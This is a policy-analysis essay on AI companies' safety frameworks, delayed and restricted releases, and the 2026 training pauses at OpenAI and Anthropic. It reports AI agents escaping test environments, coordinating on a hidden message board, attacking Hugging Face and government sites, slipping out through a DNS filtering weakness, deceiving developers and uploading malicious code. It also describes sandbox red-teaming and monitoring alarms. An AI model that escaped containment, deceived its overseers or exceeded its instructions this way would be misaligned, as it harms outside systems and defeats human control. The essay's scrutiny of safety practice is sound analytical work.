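Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what the company does, a competent body can make the company justify its actions, and that body can impose consequences. The frameworks partly meet the first condition through published test results and risk reports, hardly meet the second, and don't meet the third because they contain no consequences. Anthropic has moved slightly toward meeting the second by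 letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

California's SB 53 penalizes companies that violate their own frameworks, but a company can avoid the penalties by changing its framework first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic meets such legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations.

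The companies reply that nobody could have written good thresholds in 2023. Language models were then little more than chat programs, whereas they now browse the web, run code and act on their own. Some early requirements proved impossible to meet. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but after a year the company reported that no available technique could establish such a margin with confidence. Keeping a rule like that would have created paperwork without improving safety. Wildeford adds that trying out practices voluntarily shows lawmakers which ones work. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks much like the ones companies invented.

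This reply justifies some revisions better than others. Learning that a test is unreliable is a reason to change the test, or to act earlier because the result is uncertain, as Anthropic did in 2025, but not to change how a company responds to a dangerous model. Anthropic justified that change with a different argument, that a company pausing alone gives up too much or does no good, which has little to do with immature science. Thresholds also don't always go out of date. OpenAI applied its Critical definition for hacking, unchanged, to Astra sixteen months after publishing it.

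Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its policy, so anyone could learn on the day of the rewrite that it had dropped its promise to pause. That is better than a promise lapsing unannounced, as Amazon's may have done with the FBI. But outsiders learn of the change only after the company has decided on it. To be more credible, a company could promise six months' notice before any weakening of its policy takes effect. It could still correct mistakes, but would be unable to loosen a standard eight days before having to meet it.

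### What the texts reveal about conduct

Comparing versions of a company's policy shows what the company permits itself to do, whether its standards are getting stricter or looser, and how it explains the changes. It shows much less about whether the company follows the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses in the first year of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These were small failures, but outsiders know of them only because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the results.

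The gap between a company's safety framework and its practice can be large. OpenAI's framework discusses monitoring at length as a safeguard, yet the company was running no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and nobody could have learned this from reading the framework. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

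Companies sometimes do more than their documents require. One nonbinding goal on Anthropic's roadmap was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. That same month, Mowshowitz read the S-1 and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond admitting embedded evaluators. This was a fair reading of the text, but within five weeks the company had postponed its next training run.

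## Delayed and restricted releases

AI companies rarely postpone training, though Anthropic did in November. More often they keep customers or their own staff from using a model they have already built.

### Why a finished model is easier to hold back

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 July and plans to hold it until mid-August. If a rival releases something comparable on 15 July, the company can release its own model within days and will have lost about two weeks of sales. If the company had instead started training six weeks late, its model would not be ready until mid-August, whatever the rival did.

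The company also keeps most of the benefit of the finished model. Its engineers can use the model to write code and run experiments, or train smaller models on its answers and sell those. It can charge a few trusted customers for access while everyone else waits. It gives up revenue and perhaps some customers' loyalty, but it hasn't committed itself in Schelling's sense, because it can still release the model whenever it chooses. A delay is therefore a fairly small sacrifice, and outsiders have little reason to think it will last once a rival releases its own model.

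For the same reasons, a delay achieves less than a training pause. It keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals who would have signed up as customers, but thieves can still steal the weights, and the model can still do harm from inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the risk of a model taking unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as to release. Its models had broken into Hugging Face without help from a customer. A delay also does little to slow the field if the company uses the model in the meantime to help build its successor.

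### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the first famous attempt at a delayed release with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in convincing English. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a small version in February 2019 and released larger ones in stages while it watched for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Size of the model OpenAI released | What others had done |
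|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Nobody had published an equivalent of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Researchers in Seattle described Grover, a generator and detector of fake news as large as the full GPT-2 |
| 20 August | 774 million | Nvidia had announced a model with 8.3 billion weights a week earlier |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Two recent Brown University graduates had published their own version in August, and Salesforce a slightly larger model in September |

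OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, but anyone could download a close copy after six months. Two graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution may have prevented misuse, but GPT-2 was probably never very dangerous, since a copy of the model did no obvious harm either. Many researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and it did get publicity from headlines about an AI too dangerous to release.

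Unlike the companies in the 2026 cases, OpenAI was deciding whether to publish GPT-2's weights, which nobody can take back once strangers have downloaded them. The leading American companies now run their best models on computers they control, so they can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model after release. That weakens the case for a long delay, but a short one can still be useful if the company has a particular safeguard to finish.

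### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had a similar tool. Other people could therefore use the time this delay gave them, which had not been true of GPT-2's delay.

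The restriction lasted about two months. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and described it as similar in capability to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also made Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict safeguards on biology and hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department's order interrupted access to both.

Anthropic probably gave up substantial sales. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which customers could already buy. Many customers would presumably have paid for the better model in April.

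OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, while Mythos Preview was still restricted. The UK's AI Security Institute found the two models about equally good at hacking tasks. Defenders' head start therefore ended before the restriction did, although GPT-5.5 came with safeguards against misuse.

Similar restrictions have since become common. The technology analyst firm Futurum Group reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users. Futurum thinks the three companies reached this policy independently, so Anthropic's example may have had little influence. The companies also give up relatively little, because each can sell everyone else a version with the dangerous abilities blocked.

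### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. It had also become more persistent, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today. Persistence helps a model finish long tasks alone, but is dangerous if the model ignores limits.

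The timing was bad for OpenAI, whose annual developer conference opened the next day. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI's customers already had several new models to use. The company had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

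OpenAI also preserved much of its investment. It said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, meaning the pretrained model before further training shapes its behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. If it was effectively the replacement, customers waited two to seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned.

The delay did not slow other companies, which kept releasing models in those weeks. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked it first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.1 might have led the ranking for a few weeks in October, so OpenAI may have lost some prestige and sales because of the delay.

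The delay also left an older model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed the delay, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes it inventing identities to deceive developers and sending malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI's own data were more encouraging. Futurum Group reports that across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders would need the scores and pass marks for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor to know whether GPT-6 Astra would have met the standard that its successor missed.

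### Anthropic's release pause and limits on staff

When Amodei announced the postponed training run on 30 November, he also disclosed two measures that applied to finished models. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, which delayed some launches. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Amodei called such delays costly.

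Some press reports confused these measures with the training delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to a release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly reported that the six weeks applied to training, but also presented the news as a pause in the release of the next model, which did not yet exist. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguished the two. Eadicicco (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, covered the release pause. In the passage Johnson quotes about that pause, Amodei does not name a model or give a start date or length.

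Without those details, it is very hard to estimate what the pause cost Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 was three weeks old when Amodei disclosed the pause, and no rival's model was clearly better, so Anthropic had little commercial need to replace it yet. The pause may have cost the company a great deal if it began in the early autumn, but if it began after 9 November, it had cost little by the end of that month. The stated reason is at least specific enough that Anthropic could measure how many dangerous requests its classifiers miss and say in advance how few misses would be acceptable.

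When a company limits its employees' use of a model, it gives up a benefit that it keeps during an ordinary release delay. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that the company paused internal access to one model after the model failed in ways its tests had not caught. OpenAI had trained the model to work for long periods unattended. It built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. By September OpenAI had added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it.

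These limits address a danger that delaying a release does not, and the companies deserve credit for them. They are also almost invisible to outsiders, since no customer would notice that a company's engineers had gone without a model for a month. The companies themselves disclosed both cases. OpenAI's account is the more useful because it describes what went wrong and what changed before access resumed.

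### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Well-documented cases of holding back a finished model for safety are harder to find at the other leading companies. Google restricts access to its hacking model, Flash Cyber. Companies often miss release dates, and most of these delays are not described as restraint. Meta announced Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 and never released it, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its engineers were struggling to make it good enough. Musk first promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025 and then moved it to early 2026, without saying that safety was the reason.

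Jackson argues that companies trailing in the race, which he says include Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have huge incentives to release models despite safety concerns. Few delays are known at these companies, which is consistent with his view. But that could also be because their models were less dangerous, or because they delayed some without telling anyone.

Several companies have released models without first publishing the safety documents people expected. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later, although it had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models. Sixty British legislators later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI, as the company was then called, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety document for it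 in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

In the first two cases, finishing the document before the launch would have taken a few weeks, about as long as the delays OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so waiting for the report is no longer voluntary for them.

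### Restraint, slippage or marketing

Skeptics can offer other reasons for holding a model back. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions a wish to shut out competitors, a need to control spending before going public, and a shortage of computing power. The shortage fits a restricted release especially well, since a company without enough chips to serve everyone has to turn some customers away anyway. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its stock-market listing when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead can more easily wait, and a reputation for building alarmingly powerful models may attract investors. Mowshowitz (2026) is less dismissive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage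 and sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

It is also hard to say when a delay begins. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and refinement. By then, Microsoft had been using it in Bing for several weeks. Few people thought of those seven months as a pause, yet they were much longer than the gap between the planned launch of GPT-6.1 and the arrival of GPT-6.2.

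A company can delay the same product for different reasons. In June 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, saying that the research team had done something unexpected and worth waiting for. In July he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model, Kimi K2, the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its own. OpenAI released its model on 5 August. Extra tests made sense because OpenAI could never recall the weights once they were published, but competition would have produced the same delay.

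The companies reply that their caution has lost them business. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. His best example is the first version of Claude. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025, he said that Anthropic had held it back for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He said the decision had "real commercial consequences". This is believable, since ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, but Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how much it was giving up, and the delay did not prevent a race.

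OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Jackson adds two reasons to doubt that the GPT-6.1 announcement was a stunt: many people who work on AI sincerely think it is dangerous, and investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after its announcement two months later, so a company could not count on investors to react either well or badly.

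| Case | Length | Evidence of restraint | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | Defenders used the time to fix flaws | Too few chips to serve everyone; publicity |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Two to seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | A planned month, failed tests and awkward timing | A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product |
| Anthropic's release pause | Not stated | A specific missing safeguard | Its newest model was only three weeks old |
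| Anthropic's limits on staff | Not stated | Possible loss of research time | A model that needs close watching saves less time |
| OpenAI's limits on staff | Not stated | Published failures and remedies | The same |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing case. OpenAI had planned the launch for a particular month, a newspaper broke the news, and the company had to admit on the eve of its conference that its new model was deceptive, so the delay is unlikely to have been a publicity move. OpenAI may still have had a commercial reason for it, because businesses don't want a model that lies to them or opens applications without permission. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a launch over a serious fault, but not that it would do so over a danger that fell only on other people.

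A company could make these cases easier to judge by telling an outsider its planned release date and pass mark before testing begins, then publishing the result and saying whether its staff kept using the model.

### The delays that companies rejected

Even perfect records of announced delays would leave out the decisions that matter most, those in which a company rejects a delay and releases the model on schedule. Suppose safety staff at one company ask for ten delays and get one, while staff at another ask for one and get it. The public sees one delay at each company, although the first overruled its staff nine times.

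Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people create biological weapons unless it had the right safeguards. The model was days from release, and competitors were rushing out their own. Anthropic released it on 24 February, but the date alone doesn't show whether the company had addressed the concern or decided to accept the risk.

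In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, based on accounts from insiders, that OpenAI's safety staff had been under pressure to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

News stories about companies overruling their safety staff are too few to show how often this happens, and they probably overrepresent the worst disputes. It would be more informative for a company to record each time its safety staff recommended a delay, what it decided and why, and to publish the totals each year. It could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. An embedded evaluator could check that the record was complete, which journalists who depend on leaks cannot do.

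## Pauses in training in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

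No leading company paused training in response to the request. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have met part of the request without agreeing to it. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched xAI in July.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not work coherently as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) and were not capable of much deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is right that researchers can learn far more from today's models. But the signatories of the 2023 letter had said how they would use the time. They wanted the laboratories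 to agree on shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts. The companies still had no such protocols when their models began attacking outside systems three years later.

### Danger before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR (2026), which investigated, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. The models also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

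According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. Claude models had reached real servers through a faulty network setting in an outside partner's test environment. One uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

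These incidents strengthened the case for pausing training, because holding back a release cannot stop a model from attacking outsiders while the company is still building it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors.

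### What the chief executives endorsed

Altman was already considering a pause before Amodei published. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, and some employees had resigned. Altman's endorsement of Amodei's essay the next day is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced him.

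Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay's central idea on 12 September. It was easy to endorse because a company could agree with it and still start its next training run on schedule. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic promised only to admit embedded evaluators, and left limits on speed to the later, joint steps of the plan.

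By the evening of 12 September, four of the most powerful people in AI had publicly endorsed slowing down, but their endorsements did not commit any of them to delaying a training run. The pauses that followed came from separate decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's two-week pause over the summer applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The model can often use tools and run code during this training, which also gives it chances to escape. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then restored each kind of work separately. It admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research".

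OpenAI used this time to build stronger barriers and better alarms. It designed the new network controls so that a single failure would not let a model reach the internet. If monitoring raised a top-priority alarm, OpenAI expected staff to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

On 20 September an agent still got out. Its task was to look up information, and when it couldn't reach a search engine directly, it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, 北京商报 reports, so the alarms built over the summer had worked. The escape shows that OpenAI had returned to large-scale training before it had closed every way out. It doesn't show that the stricter barriers were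 badly designed, because the company had only begun to install them in August.

OpenAI announced its second pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The pause covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the latest models inside the company. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers were unaffected. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and said it would start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

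The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which made its own confidence the condition for restarting. It also said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This was 28 days after it announced the pause, but the pause may have been shorter if OpenAI restarted some work before saying so. One tracker lists the pause as 11 days, which could be right only if training resumed long before the October announcement. OpenAI may also have continued pretraining throughout, since the restart concerned reinforcement learning and internal use.

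OpenAI could at least show what it had done with the few weeks' delay. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline replacement for the internet in which models can train, surrounded by several layers of isolation. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these defenses. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs on them), new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks meant to be separate.

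### What the September pause cost OpenAI

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a statement that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders had known about the pause for two months by then, but the claim about its cost is hard to check.

The pause certainly set OpenAI back, because the company discarded a training run and its researchers could not use their best models normally. But its products stayed on sale, so it kept its revenue. It could also have used some of the computers freed by the pause to serve customers, since two weeks earlier a shortage of computing capacity had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks after announcing that training had resumed, so the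 pause did not take it out of competition for long.

Experts interviewed by the Russian business outlet BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time and suspected that the pause was partly for publicity. Publicity seems unlikely to have been the main motive, because OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had misbehaved on government websites, and continuing to train with a known hole in its defenses would have risked another attack for which victims could sue. A better objection is that almost any company would have stopped under those circumstances. The pause shows that OpenAI will interrupt important work to fix a fault that has already embarrassed it, but not that it would slow down when nothing has gone wrong.

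### Anthropic postpones its next model

Anthropic's delay is more informative for that reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces a passage of the November essay in which Amodei says Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He gave that standard, not an incident or a credible fear of one, as his reason for moving the start of pretraining from November to January. Security here means protecting the new model's weights from theft.

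The delay of "at least six weeks" fits a planned start of 20 November, six weeks before 1 January. If Anthropic had planned to start earlier in November, the delay is longer, and a planned start of 1 November would make it at least two months. Either way, part of the delay had probably passed by the time Amodei announced it on the 30th. Rivals could not have responded to that part because they did not know about it.

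Anthropic has also kept the option to extend the delay, ABC News reports, and it alone will decide in January whether to use it.

The delay applies only to the pretraining of one model. Anthropic can continue reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained, run smaller experiments, and improve and sell its products. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from the later stages of training, so Anthropic's models can keep getting better while the next pretraining run is delayed.

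Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. This resembles the pause that Irving proposed, in which a company transfers its capability researchers instead of leaving them idle. The effect may outlast the delay, because if those staff stay in safety work after January, fewer people will work on the next model's abilities. The effect also depends on which staff move, since moving product engineers slows new features, while moving researchers who design new training methods would slow progress at the frontier. 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, frozen the settings of some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended nonessential training. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reads the November essay as describing a move of researchers from capabilities to alignment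 and safety.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, autumn | Anthropic, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest run for longer | Training, testing and tool use by the latest models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Why | Attack on Hugging Face; a possibly Critical model | Another escape | A higher standard, with no incident |
| Length | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | At most about four weeks after the announcement | At least six weeks |
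| Who decided when to resume | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

The second restraint in the same essay is Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on its successors. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the rule experimental and a small first step toward a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

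Anthropic's 14-day wait gives staff time to test a new model before it starts writing the code and designing the experiments that shape its successor. Otherwise, a model with a hidden fault could pass it on. In his outline for legislation, Amodei suggests a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

How much either rule slows research depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose that it would let researchers work *s* times as fast as they do with the old one. If they must wait *d* days before using it, they keep working at the old speed in the meantime, and the next model arrives later by

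extra time = *d* × (1 − 1/*s*)

provided the project takes longer than the wait. The table gives the result in days for some illustrative values.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 50% faster | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |

Even if each new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day rule would delay the next one by only a week. Such a short delay would do Anthropic little harm, so the company is likely to keep the rule, but the rule is unlikely to slow the field. Its value lies in the testing and in establishing a pause that a law could later lengthen and apply to everyone.

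The rule also leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier, when training has finished, and whether a piece of research improves capabilities or safety, although much AI research does both. The company could use an unfinished version of a model before the 14 days begin.

### Would Anthropic have waited anyway?

Archimedes, a reader of the LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. AI companies work in cycles, and a company can't use the same computers for pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time, so it may give up very little by pausing between pretraining runs.

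Amodei's wording is some evidence against this. He writes that the company moved a start date from November to January, which implies that it had planned to start in November. If the plan had always been January, the statement would be false, and Anthropic is now a listed company whose shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose a sham pause, which is plausible because many people in the company must know when the run was due to start. But we still don't know how firm the November date was. Large training runs often slip for technical reasons, so even without any safety concern, Anthropic might not have started until December.

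RogerDearnaley defends the company's position as rational. He supposes that AI has roughly an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% if somebody else does. Those odds would make it a mistake for Anthropic to stop permanently and leave the field to others, but they are a much weaker reason to reject a delay. A six-week delay that gave a rival a 25% chance of getting there first would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome under Anthropic from 80% to about 87%. It is uncertain whether six weeks of safety work can do that much. The assumption that Anthropic is safer than its rivals is also open to question, and every company in the race can assume the same about itself.

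Mowshowitz questions a more basic premise of Amodei's case, that careful work can make the risks very small, and complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. If Amodei is right, six weeks spent on security and alignment will make training substantially safer. But if controlling much more capable models requires a scientific advance that nobody has made, Anthropic will start the same dangerous run in January, only with better security.

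### Six weeks against American rivals

Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" is fair by his own figures. If American rivals are three months apart, six weeks is half the gap. In the earlier worked example, a company with a three-month lead lost money by delaying unless its rival matched more than half the delay. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Anthropic was also giving up more progress per week than it would have then.

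Other facts make the delay a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic had the top-ranked model when it announced the delay, and customers will not see the effect of a late pretraining run until the resulting model would have been ready, perhaps months from now. OpenAI had also lost several weeks in the autumn, as RogerDearnaley points out, so Anthropic may have been giving up time that its closest rival had already lost. OpenAI mainly stopped a different stage of training, and not to match Anthropic, but its reason for stopping made no difference to Anthropic's competitive position.

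No other leading company had announced a matching delay by early December. The nearest thing to a reply was OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposes that the laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits only when developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

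They want companies to share limits because a cautious company that acted alone could fall behind. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin notes, they don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The proposal could become important if companies or governments adopt it, but as a response to a six-week delay, it doesn't stop OpenAI from using those six weeks.

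If no other company matches Anthropic's delay within a few days, that proves little. OpenAI needed time to decide on its own pauses, and a rival might reasonably wait to see whether Anthropic extends the delay. But if no company has matched it by the end of January, it will be hard to describe Anthropic's delay as the start of a race to the top.

### How much time the lead over China allows

Amodei's main argument for limiting any slowdown is that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, so American companies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese developers. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

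On those figures, if every American company delayed each new model by six weeks and Chinese developers never slowed, a six-month lead would cover four delays and a twelve-month lead eight. This leaves room for what Anthropic has done, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk, unless the lead grows or China slows down too. So he wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it seeks an understanding with Beijing on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the country has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

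Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a slowdown by all American companies than against a slowdown by one. If Anthropic pauses alone, it falls behind OpenAI and Google, but they keep building and the American lead over China stays almost the same. A company that cites China as a reason for not pausing alone therefore needs a further argument, such as that its American rivals would copy the pause, or that they are too careless to be trusted with first place.

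The lead also depends partly on what American companies do. Chinese developers can train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, so they have less to copy when American progress slows. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder and that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result. But if a Chinese group stole a leading model's weights, the lead would disappear immediately. Anthropic is using its delay partly to prevent such a theft, so the delay could preserve more of the lead than it gives up.

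President Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same race. Condon reports that in September, after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot". If the lead is that large, the country could be more cautious than Amodei proposes and still stay ahead. Trump's position makes sense only because he also thinks the fears are overblown, and so sees nothing to gain from slowing down.

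### What to look for in January

Anthropic has named a month that outsiders can watch for, which OpenAI did not do in September. Anthropic has also said that it will judge whether its standard of security and alignment is high enough. Whether the company keeps its promise will depend on what it discloses and when it starts.

| What happens | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts in January or later, and Anthropic says what improved and an embedded evaluator confirms it | Kept |
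| Pretraining starts in January, and Anthropic says only that it is satisfied | Kept as to the date; nobody outside can judge the standard |
| Anthropic postpones the start again and says what fell short | Extended |
| Pretraining began before January, or Anthropic begins a comparable run under another name | Dropped |
| Anthropic starts in January although its own staff or evaluators say that the standard has not been met | Dropped in substance |
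| January passes without any announcement | Unknown |

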